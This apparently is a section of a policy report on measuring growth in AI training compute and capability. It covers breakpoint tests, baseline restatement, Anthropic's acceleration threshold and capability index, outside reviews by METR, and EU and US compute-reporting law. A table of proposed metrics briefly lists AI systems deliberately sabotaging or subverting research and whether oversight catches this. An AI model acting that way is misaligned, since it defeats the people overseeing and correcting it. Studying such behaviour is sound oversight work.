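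Fitted growth rates still depend on which models the analyst includes. Sevilla and colleagues warn against fitting trends to record-setters, because a few exceptionally expensive projects can dominate the fit. Epoch AI's 2024 compute analysis used the ten largest models at any given time. Using any number from 5 to 20 kept estimated growth between 5.2- and 5.4-fold a year. Epoch AI's earlier definition, which selected models far above the average for their time, would have given 3.7-fold a year from the same database.

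If companies release many small models alongside a few large ones, the average across all models can grow slowly while the frontier grows fast. Which models to include should depend on the question. A regulator concerned about the most capable systems needs data on the frontier, while someone forecasting demand for chips also needs data on the rest of the market.

Short periods contain few models, so growth rates fitted to them are too uncertain to show whether growth has sped up or slowed down. Epoch AI found that compute for notable models grew 4.4-fold a year between February 2022 and May 2024, close to its long-run figure, but the 90 per cent interval ran from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold. For OpenAI's five main GPT models alone, it found 10.9-fold growth, with an interval from 4-fold to 63-fold.

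### Testing for a real change of pace

Growth rates that differ by base year may still reflect a real change in growth. To find out, an analyst has to check whether a trend whose slope changes fits the data better than a single straight line. The comparison has to correct for the added flexibility of the changing slope, which nearly always improves the fit.

Epoch AI did this for the ECI using the 17 record-setting models:

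1. It tried 5,000 possible breakpoints and fitted two lines for each, forcing them to meet at the breakpoint. This prevents the kind of hidden drop found in the compute data.
2. It chose the date with the smallest total squared error, 8 April 2024. The index rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, which makes the slope ratio 1.85.
3. It compared the result with a single line using two standard scores, AIC and BIC, which reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters. Lower is better. The broken line scored 43.6 on AIC and 47.0 on BIC, while the single line scored 48.8 and 50.4.
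4. It repeated the comparison on 2,000 random resamples of the record-setters. The broken line won 90 per cent of the time on AIC and about 80 per cent on BIC.

This is good evidence that growth accelerated but poor evidence of how much or when. The 90 per cent interval is 1.3 to 3.1 for the slope ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the breakpoint. A report that gives only "a 90 per cent acceleration in April 2024" omits most of that uncertainty.

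Growth was also uneven during the slower period before the break. The top score rose by about 13 points a year between GLaM, a Google model from December 2021, and GPT-4, then almost stalled until May 2024. The early scores have very wide error ranges, so the fast start may be partly noise. Still, the pattern suggests that some of the measured acceleration is recovery from an unusually flat year.

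The same kind of test gives a different result for compute. For the ten largest models, Epoch AI found that growth slowed around January 2018, and a trend with a change of slope beat a single line in every resample. For notable models as a whole, no alternative was reliably better than steady exponential growth. A capability breakpoint in 2024 therefore isn't evidence that compute growth changed then too.

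### Predicting data the curve hasn't seen

A harder test is to fit a curve to early data and check how well it predicts later results. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this with four capability measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch AI compared eight curves for the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line meant exponential growth in hours. The simplest curve was a straight line, and another allowed a single breakpoint. Five more curved upward in different ways, including a hyperbola that would reach infinity on a finite date. The eighth used one line for reasoning models and another for all other models.

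It fitted each curve to an early part of the data, predicted the later results, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It measured accuracy mainly by the average error over the following six months. To test whether the ranking was stable, it left out individual results or short stretches of the data and checked whether a different curve then ranked first.

The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single line fitted from 2023 onward. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models generally predicted best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Epoch AI's later ECI figures are consistent with this: the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, and non-reasoning models have risen 6.

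A growth rate measured from just before the first reasoning models to just after them includes a jump in level that may not recur. Starting after the jump gives a better estimate of continuing growth, but relies on fewer models.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in recent training. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test might have missed a change. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that other skills may not have sped up as much.

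Several upward curves predicted almost as well as the separate lines, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate. It also chose its list of curves in 2026, when reasoning models were already known. A forecaster in 2023 would have had no reason to include a separate line for them.

If companies release models more often, the record can seem to rise faster simply because small gains appear sooner. Checking for this is useful in any growth report. In this study, Epoch AI did so by repeating its analysis with only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and again with daily values that filled in the gaps between records. Its main conclusions held in each version.

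### Restating a base year

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol's *Corporate Standard*, a widely used set of climate accounting rules from the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, requires a company to choose a base year with verifiable emissions data and explain the choice. If a single year would not be typical, the company can use an average of several consecutive years.

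The company must also publish a policy for recalculating the base year. It restates the old figure when any of these has a significant effect:

- a merger, an acquisition or a sale of part of the business
- a change in the calculation method, or better data
- the discovery of an error, or of several small errors that add up

The company sets and discloses its own significance threshold, and a verifier checks that the company follows it. The company must apply its recalculation policy whether the restatement raises or lowers the base-year figure. Ordinary growth or decline in the business never triggers a recalculation, because the comparison is meant to measure that change.

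The same rule would work for training compute. The invented project described earlier used 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the European Commission's count and 28.2 × 10²⁴ by the whole-project count. Suppose the developer reports the first figure, then switches to the whole-project count a year later and reports 60 × 10²⁴ for its next project. The published figures would show 6.3-fold growth, but restating the base using the whole-project count would reduce that to 2.1-fold.

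When one developer buys another, the baseline for its company-wide total also needs to include the acquired company's compute. If a developer that used 10 units of compute buys one that used 5, and the combined company uses 30 the next year, its compute has doubled from 15, not tripled from 10.

When a company can't recalculate an old figure because the records no longer exist, the *Corporate Standard* lets it estimate the missing data or keep the old figure and disclose the change. AI measurements often have this problem. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on the revised tasks, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. Its trend from 2019 combines old and new measurements, and METR labels the older ones so that readers can tell them apart.

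A restated figure should appear beside the original, with the date and reason for the change. Otherwise a reader comparing two reports can't tell whether the model's score changed because someone corrected a mistake, retested the model or recalculated the whole index.

### Fixing the baseline in advance

A developer that chooses its base year after seeing the results can nearly always find a flattering one. To prevent this, it could publish its choices before the next set of figures exists and keep them for several years. A growth report would then state:

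- the base date or model, the reason for choosing it and when the developer committed to it
- which models qualify, and whether the rate comes from two endpoints or a fitted line
- the number of models in the period and the margin of error
- the version of the benchmark or index, with all scores from the same version
- the policy for restating old figures, and any restatements since the last report
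- for a claimed change of pace, the breakpoint, how the developer chose it and how well a single line fits

The developer should also report growth over at least one longer and one shorter period, using dates set in advance. For GPT-6 Astra, it could report 11.9 points a year since GPT-4 alongside 15.8 since GPT-5. If the developer later changes the base year, it should report growth from both the old and new base years for a time, so readers can see how much of the new growth rate comes from the change of base year.

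## Whether AI development has sped up against its own past

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written safety thresholds that compare the present pace of AI progress with a past pace. The choice of baseline therefore affects both how fast a company's growth looks and when the company should strengthen its safeguards. Since April 2026, Anthropic has published its attempts to apply such a threshold, and they show that a change in pace is hard to measure even for a company with full access to its own data.

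### Thresholds set as multiples of past progress

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 2, which Anthropic adopted in October 2024 and replaced in February 2026, set a threshold for growth in effective compute. The threshold would be reached if the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew as much in one year as it would have in two years at the average pace of 2018 to 2024. Anthropic estimated that average at about 35-fold a year, which made the threshold about 1,000-fold growth in one year.

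Doubling the pace of growth fits two years' growth into one, which squares the yearly growth factor. Growth of 35-fold a year would become 35 × 35, or 1,225-fold. In a smaller example from the current policy, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, for ninefold growth in total. Doubling that pace gives 81-fold growth a year, not 18-fold.

| Growth per year at baseline | At twice the pace | At five times the pace | Change of pace if the yearly factor only doubles |
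|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 16× | 1,024× | 1.5 times as fast |
| 9× | 81× | 59,000× | 1.3 times as fast |
| 35× | 1,225× | 53 million× | 1.2 times as fast |

Squaring also magnifies errors. If efficiency might have improved either twofold or tenfold a year during the baseline period, the baseline is uncertain by a factor of 5 and the threshold by a factor of 25.

Version 3 dropped the fixed multiple. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the revision that took effect on 8 July, gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two parts:

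- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant AI contributions to research.
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering caused much of this doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or general productivity, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

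Anthropic revised version 3 four times between February and July 2026, and on 1 September it was still applying the same two conditions.

The new test measures capability instead of effective compute, and it requires evidence about the cause. Its baseline no longer has dates, so Anthropic has to decide when AI's contributions to research became significant. That choice can affect the result as much as the measurement does. On the public ECI, twice the pace before April 2024 is 16.6 points a year, only slightly above the recent rate, while twice the pace since then is 31 points a year.

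OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 uses 2024 as its reference year for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. One way for a model to reach "Critical" is to produce a generational improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months.

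OpenAI's threshold of five times the pace is much higher than Anthropic's doubling. It is also hard to apply, because OpenAI decides what counts as a generation, and the gap between two named models can vary in size.

### Anthropic's own capability index

Anthropic first tested for acceleration in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners because of its hacking skills. A system card is the report on a model's abilities and safety tests that a developer publishes at release. The card introduced the Anthropic ECI (AECI), an adaptation of Epoch AI's index.

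The AECI uses the same statistical method as the public index, the ECI, but different data. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Only a few models and benchmarks link the two sets of results, so AECI and ECI scores aren't comparable. Outsiders can apply the method to public scores but can't reproduce Anthropic's numbers.

To look for acceleration, Anthropic took these steps:

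1. It took the highest score for each of its models across reasoning settings, and kept only the models that set a new record.
2. It chose a breakpoint, fitted one straight line before it and another after it, and calculated the slope ratio.
3. It did this for three breakpoints, at each of the three models before the latest release.

The slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. The lowest figure is just under the doubling in Anthropic's policy, and the highest is more than twice that.

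The range is wide because the later segments are very short. In the card for its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line through its eight record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6. The line rose 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend. The table shows the slope ratio that this one gap produces, assuming the model at the breakpoint was exactly on the old line.

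| Time from breakpoint to Mythos Preview | Later slope, points per year | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 48.4 | 3.6 |
| 4 months | 31.0 | 2.3 |
| 6 months | 25.2 | 1.9 |
| 12 months | 19.4 | 1.4 |

A single high score can therefore produce almost any ratio in Anthropic's range. The ratio can't distinguish a lasting speedup from a one-time jump followed by a return to the old pace.

Mythos Preview's score was also uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic estimated the error by refitting the index 100 times, each time using a random 80 per cent of the benchmarks. It also refitted the index with groups of benchmarks and models removed. Another check used only the data available at each past release, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at the time. Anthropic concluded that the trend bent upward, but that the size of the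 bend varied a lot with the data and method.

### What happened after Mythos Preview

If Mythos Preview was a one-time jump, later models should stay about the same distance above the old line, but if the pace doubled, that distance should grow by another 13.6 points a year.

The next models showed no further acceleration. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 point above the old line, within the margin of error. Anthropic reportedly also corrected an error in how it had anchored the scale. Claude Opus 4.8, from May, was also on the line. Neither model scored as high as Mythos Preview, so their scores couldn't show whether Anthropic's best models were still improving faster than before.

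Claude Mythos 5, released in June alongside a more restricted version, Claude Fable 5, was a better test. Anthropic found no sustained, AI-caused doubling of the pace. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was the first model in its Opus line to score above the old trend. The company didn't interpret this as another change of slope, but said the evidence wasn't conclusive.

Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, puts Mythos 5.1 about as far above the old line as other recent Mythos models. If the pace had doubled, the gap would have grown from 5.8 points in April to about 11 by September. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview shifted the whole line upward once but did not permanently speed up progress. It again found no sustained doubling of the pace when it released Claude Opus 5.5 later that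 month.

Anthropic refits the index for each card, and old scores change.

| Model | AECI in the July card | AECI in the September card | 95% range in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 159.5 | 156.3 to 165.5 |
| Opus 5 | 162.1 | 160.7 | 157.4 to 167.1 |
| Mythos 5.1 | – | 162.0 | 158.2 to 169.0 |

Mythos 5.1's September score is slightly lower than Opus 5's July score, but in the September edition Mythos 5.1 scores 1.3 points higher than Opus 5. In that edition, the index rose 2.5 points in the roughly 12 weeks from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, or about 11 points a year. That is close to the old pace. A doubled pace would have added 6 points in those 12 weeks, well above the actual rise, though the ranges overlap heavily.

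These scores also leave out unreleased models. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic has an internal model that appears more powerful than its Mythos models and doesn't plan to release it. A trend based on released models can miss an acceleration already under way inside the company.

### Whether AI caused the jump

Anthropic's policy is about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. A higher slope isn't enough to meet the policy's criterion, because a developer can also progress faster by hiring more people, buying more chips or having a good idea. Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI hadn't doubled the pace of its progress before Mythos Preview.

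Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it credits for the jump, who said they had made them without much help from the models of the time. It considers this its most direct evidence, but keeps the details secret because they would reveal its research. It gave external reviewers more information, but other readers have to take the claim on trust.

Anthropic also pointed out that the jump came before anyone could have used Mythos Preview to develop another model. Any AI contribution to the jump would have come from older, weaker models, and Mythos Preview's contribution could only appear in later models.

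Another reason is that early claims about the model were overstated. In its first weeks of use, staff credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions of its own. Anthropic checked and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, and that in some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan a person had specified. Anthropic admits that it followed up only positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody reported.

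More productive researchers don't speed up the whole project by the same factor, because they still need compute to test promising ideas at scale. Anthropic also expects diminishing returns from more research effort.

The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, offers another explanation for the jump, that Mythos Preview was a larger model. That would also rule out AI as the main cause, because Anthropic's policy treats extra compute as a separate factor. Anthropic credits human research but hasn't published a breakdown that would let outsiders separate its effect from that of model size.

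The slope test also can't show how much AI is contributing to progress. Anthropic uses the test to rule out AI-driven acceleration, reasoning that if progress hasn't sped up overall, AI can't have sped it up. But in September the company said that its staff's use of recent models had been a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress. If progress would have slowed without AI, a steady trend line would hide AI's effect. The trend can still show that progress hasn't reached the policy's threshold, a doubling of its rate.

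### Surveys, internal tests and the automation index

Anthropic surveyed 18 people about whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four thought it had a 50 per cent chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic didn't hold follow-up conversations, but suspected they would have lowered these numbers, as they had for an earlier model.

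In a separate survey, technical staff estimated how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about fourfold, a measure that a few very large answers affect less than they would an ordinary average. The answers are subjective, and staff may overrate a new tool or underrate one they have grown used to.

Anthropic used to rely on a set of automated research tasks, since a model that failed them couldn't have sped up research much. Recent models pass nearly all of them, so the tasks no longer provide evidence that a model is below the threshold. In one task, a model has to make a piece of chip software run faster. Anthropic treats a 300-fold speed-up as equal to 40 hours of expert work, and Mythos Preview reached 399-fold.

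Anthropic has since built a harder test, CoBench, from problems its engineers had already solved. The model being tested gets the company's code, logs, documents and internal messages as they were at a past date, and has to find the cause of a fault. Another model grades its answer against the cause the engineers identified. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its researchers would score at least 85 per cent, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that. It also scored slightly below Opus 5, although staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work, so small differences on the test may not mean much.

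The R&D Automation Index, which Anthropic published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which let it cover a large amount, but these models may overrate work done by similar models. The same work could also receive a different rating if the rating model changes between two dates. Anthropic could address both problems by having people rate a sample and by re-rating old work whenever the rating model changes.

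The share of work Claude does is different from how much Claude speeds the work up. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would finish 1.35 times as fast. The speedup could be larger if Claude also helped with the other 74 per cent, or smaller if people spent much of the saved time checking Claude's work. The index rose steeply in the same months that the AECI showed no further acceleration, so AI can lead much more of the work without an equally large effect on measured progress, at least at first.

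### From faster researchers to faster progress

How far Anthropic is from its threshold depends largely on how much research speeds up when researchers become more productive. Anthropic estimates that AI now makes its staff roughly four times as productive, and would need to make them about 40 times as productive to double the pace of progress. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that a fourfold speed-up in labour makes progress about 1.75 times as fast.

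To compare the two estimates, suppose that progress rises as a power of labour productivity:

pace of progress = (labour speed-up)^a

Redwood's figures imply that a is about 0.40, since 4^0.40 is about 1.75. Anthropic's imply about 0.19, since 40^0.19 is about 2.

| Labour speed-up | Pace of progress with Redwood's figures | Pace of progress with Anthropic's figures |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 1.75× | 1.3× |
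| 5.6× | 2.0× | 1.4× |
| 10× | 2.5× | 1.5× |
| 40× | 4.4× | 2.0× |

Both estimates put the present acceleration below twofold, but they disagree about how far it is from doubling the pace. To reach that point, staff would need to become 40 per cent more productive than they are now on Redwood's figures, and ten times as productive on Anthropic's. The estimates also imply very different yearly growth. If effective compute would otherwise grow ninefold a year, it would grow about 17-fold at 1.3 times the pace and about 47-fold at 1.75 times.

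The table treats the two kinds of speed-up as comparable, but survey answers about individual tasks may not correspond to a fourfold increase in research labour. Someone who writes code four times as fast but spends half the day in meetings or waiting for experiments is much less than four times as productive overall.

### METR's outside reviews

Anthropic has let METR examine some of the evidence behind these judgements. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, a regular assessment of the dangers from its models. Anthropic argued there that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research in any field was very low.

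METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes what Anthropic shared that the public couldn't see:

- an internal review of the report
- some results from its monitoring for signs of faster AI research
- the questions in its staff survey, and details of its follow-up with the people who answered
- five passages that it had removed from the public report

An outsider would most need the monitoring results and survey follow-up to check whether AI caused an acceleration. But METR saw only "some results" of the monitoring, so it couldn't rule out contrary signs in the rest.

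METR published two versions of its review in May because it expected Anthropic to revise the report. It recommends the original, which assesses the report as Anthropic first submitted it.

METR also assessed Mythos 5.1 before its release, and Anthropic published the findings in the system card. METR received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, interviewed a member of Anthropic's staff, and had ten working days to test the model. Mythos 5.1 did much better than Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 on a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR considered this consistent with an above-trend gain in some skills relevant to AI research, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained its models specifically for similar tasks.

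The model performed below expert level on tests that called for open-ended research and careful argument. METR suspected the model's abilities weren't enough to fully automate AI research or drastically speed it up. This supports Anthropic's view, but METR stressed that it hadn't set out to check compliance with any particular threshold.

### Fourteen proposed metrics

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose metrics for how far companies have automated AI research, and how this affects progress and human oversight. They argue that no single metric is reliable enough on its own.

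| Source of data | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI performance on research tasks; comparisons of AI, humans and mixed teams; whether oversight catches deliberate sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; gains in compute efficiency |
| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's role in high-stakes decisions |
| Daily operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-generated work, by level of review; attempts by AI systems to subvert research |
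| Company records | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance; how the company divides its compute; compute's share of research spending; actions that AI may take with or without approval |

Several of these metrics could show automation that benchmarks miss. If researchers spent less time writing code and more time directing AI systems and checking their output, that would be strong evidence of automation. A shift of compute towards running models inside the company would also be evidence of automation, but neither change would show that progress was faster.

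Company records are the easiest evidence to collect, but changes in them can have causes other than automation. If a company spends $700 million on compute and $300 million on staff, then doubles only its compute budget, compute's share of spending rises from 70 to 82 per cent without any automation. Headcount can also mislead. Chan and colleagues point out that it could rise until AI research is fully automated, because people become more valuable when AI helps them and some work still depends on them.

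Gains in compute efficiency are the most direct measure of AI progress, but again they don't show what caused it. Randomised comparisons of people working with and without AI are better for identifying the cause, but they are expensive and their results depend on the tasks and people chosen. Chan and colleagues rate these comparisons as moderately feasible. They also want companies to report results for safety research separately, since AI could speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety.

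### Two readings of the 2026 evidence

One reading is that Anthropic had a single large gain in early 2026 and then continued at its old pace. Its later models fall on a line roughly parallel to the old trend, the staff involved credit human research for the jump, and its internal measures showed no break in trend when Opus 5 arrived. On this reading, AI may have helped keep progress steady but hasn't doubled its pace.

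On the other reading, AI has begun to accelerate progress, but the measures are too slow or too weak to show it. Anthropic says that its indicators lag, its strongest model is unreleased, and Claude leads far more of its research than in February. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company believes Claude has made its research significantly faster by writing most of its code, though not yet twice as fast. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that it was less confident than before that it was still below the threshold, and it reported early signs of potential acceleration.

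The scores fit a one-time jump better than a sustained doubling of pace, at least for released models up to September. They are much less informative about a smaller acceleration. Anthropic's recent scores have 95 per cent ranges of roughly 5 points either side. If the errors in two scores are independent, the difference between them is uncertain by about 7 points either way. Doubling the old pace would add 13.6 points a year to the previous yearly gain, so the added gain would take about six months to exceed that uncertainty. At 1.75 times the old pace it would take about eight months, and at 1.3 times about 21 months. Comparing more models would shorten these times, as would errors shared between the scores.

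Anthropic could probably detect a doubling of its pace within a year, but by then its models might have had months to speed up the next round of research. Its policy allows for this by applying the threshold to an expected doubling as well as an observed one. However, predicting a doubling depends on the same disputed estimates of how labour affects progress.

Anthropic could settle much of the disagreement with data that it already has or could collect:

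- *Scores for its strongest internal models.* It could publish each model's distance from the trend before Mythos Preview, with all scores from one edition and the dates on which it finished training. At twice the old pace, the distance would grow by a little over one point a month.
- *Harder benchmarks.* These would narrow the error ranges at the top of the index, where most existing tests are too easy.
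- *Randomised research projects.* It could assign similar projects to teams with its newest model, with an older one or with no AI, give them equal compute, and count the improvements that hold up in larger training runs. This would measure how much AI speeds up progress itself, not just individual tasks.
- *A record of each major improvement.* For every large gain in efficiency or capability, it could log who or what proposed the idea, ran the experiments and decided to adopt it. Reviewers could check the log without publishing the ideas.

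The randomised projects would be the most informative, because they would test the estimates that Redwood and Anthropic disagree on. They would also put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage, since it would have to keep some researchers from using its best model while competitors used theirs. Even a small trial could help show how close Anthropic is to its threshold. If teams with the newest model produced 1.75 times as many lasting improvements as teams without AI, that would suggest it was close, while 1.3 times as many would suggest it was much further away.

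## Who must be told, and who audits the report

A few companies hold most of the records that could settle how fast compute and capability are growing. Some people want developers to publish the figures, others want developers to report them confidentially to a regulator, and others want independent auditors to read the records and publish a conclusion.

### Publication, confidential reporting and audit

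Publishing the figures lets anyone check and use them. For example, Epoch AI used DeepSeek's published chip-hours to test whether the stated cost of V3 was plausible. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, argues in a 2026 report on automated AI research that published figures would let outside experts model trends and help governments respond. It adds that companies used to be more open. In 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture, training method and data in detail, and in 2022 Google published detailed scaling laws.

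The main objection is that disclosure could reveal trade secrets, and its strength depends on which figures are disclosed. Anyone who knows two of the three quantities in the 6 × P × D formula can calculate the third. If a developer published a total of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a training set of 15 trillion tokens, competitors could calculate that the model used about 270 billion parameters for each token. The total alone would reveal much less. IFP considers the commercial and geopolitical risks manageable because the leading companies in the US and China probably already know most of the general technical facts. It accepts that details of new breakthroughs may need to stay out of public reports, and that some information should go only to the US government.

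Confidential reporting protects those details, but the public then depends on the regulator to check them. Auditors could check them instead. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that publication alone isn't enough because many relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. For example, an auditor with access to the job logs can check whether a compute total includes reinforcement learning or a teacher model, which readers can't tell from the total alone.

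A developer could combine the three approaches by publishing its total and growth rate, giving the regulator the inputs, and letting an auditor read the logs.

### The compute figure in EU law

European law comes closest to requiring a usable number. A developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission about a model that meets the threshold. This deadline remains in the version of the law on the Commission's *Article 52* page, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026. The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, that means the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a description of how the developer estimated it.

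A developer may argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite its compute. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission strongly advises developers who make this argument to include details such as the number of parameters and training examples. Developers who don't contest the classification can leave these details out, so the Commission may have little to check their reported compute against.

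The public learns even less. Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade-secret protection, but doesn't require it to publish their training compute. The list doesn't show which models passed 10²⁵ FLOP, because the Commission can also designate a model for its capabilities or impact.

Developers record more detail in the *Model Documentation Form*, which is part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The form sets out how precise each entry must be. Companies that don't sign the Code must still document their training compute under Annex XI of the AI Act.

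| Entry | For the Commission's AI Office | For national authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude |
| Method of measuring compute | Description | Description |
| Training time | Days elapsed, and chip-days for each type of chip | A range, such as 1 to 3 months |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range, such as 100 to 500 billion |
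| Size of the training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure |
| Energy used in training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures |

The AI Office could use these entries to compare the two standard estimates of training compute, one based on the model's design and the other on the hardware used. The form's sample entries show how, although they aren't meant to describe a single model. Training a model with 73 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The sample chip-days, 400,000 on A100s and 200,000 on H100s, could supply at most 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The sample compute total is 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 3.7 times the design estimate and would require 86 per cent utilisation of the chips. If a developer submitted that combination, the AI Office would have good reason to question it.

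National authorities couldn't do this check with their coarser figures, and would struggle to detect growth at all. If compute grows fourfold a year, it takes about 20 months to increase tenfold, so the reported order of magnitude could stay the same for more than a year.

Developers hand over the compute entries only if the AI Office requests them. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, and cover only what is strictly necessary. Companies that build products on the model receive other parts of the form, but not the compute or energy figures.

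Neither the notification nor the form requires developers to report a growth rate. The AI Office could build its own series by requesting the forms for a developer's successive models. That series would be less reliable because developers may choose their own estimation method, so a change of method could look like growth. Figures for the baseline years may also arrive late, because developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models released before 2 August 2025.

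The Commission could fix the first problem with a delegated act on how to measure compute. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), a February summary of an internal Commission note, lists a review of the compute threshold as a priority for the year and energy reporting as something to set aside. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

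### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Until 2 August 2026, the Commission couldn't enforce any of these duties on developers of general-purpose models. Since then, its AI Office has been able to request documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Developers can be fined for failing to notify alone.

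An auditor checking compute needs the power to request documents more than the power to test the model, because tests measure what a model can do, not how many operations were used to train it.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests within a month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq describes one set of requests about safety, security, external evaluation and monitoring, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, about copyright and summaries of training data. It mentions no questions about compute. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. An employee could use it to report an undeclared training run.

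In November, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, sent EU leaders an open letter about enforcement. They argued that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves, and called for the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, for example on compute use (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission was by then asking OpenAI and Anthropic follow-up questions, but these concerned safety incidents and how hard new models are to monitor.

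### What US law requires

The first US reporting duty came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers had to tell the federal government about current and planned training, how they protected the model's parameters, and the results of their safety tests. The order didn't expressly require them to report the total compute used to train each model, but it did require reports on large computing clusters to include each cluster's total computing power.

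In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed turning these duties into quarterly reports, which would have been a first step towards a record of growth. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department finalised the rule.

California then adopted the same threshold. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) says that SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers have to publish a transparency report when they release a model, and the largest developers must include summaries of their risk assessments and of the role of outside evaluators. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* notes that they may redact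 trade secrets. Compute determines whether the law applies, but developers don't have to publish their totals or explain how they calculated them.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as structured transparency that can build evidence for later regulation. The law will add little evidence about compute, because developers only have to decide whether their training compute exceeds its threshold.

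New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses 10²⁶ operations as a threshold. Like SB 53, it requires the companies it covers to publish a framework for managing serious risks, including those from models they use only internally. IFP finds that US federal and state laws rarely require companies to disclose their compute use or the pace of their progress.

Illinois' SB 315 provides for yearly outside audits from 2028, a provision California's law lacks. But an auditor can confirm a compute figure only if the developer has to produce one. An audit of safety procedures alone would not add to what the public knows about growth.

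| Rule | What it requires on training compute | Method | Growth over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act notification | A figure, sent to the Commission | Yes | No |
| EU documentation form | A figure, sent on request | Yes | No, but the AI Office could compare forms |
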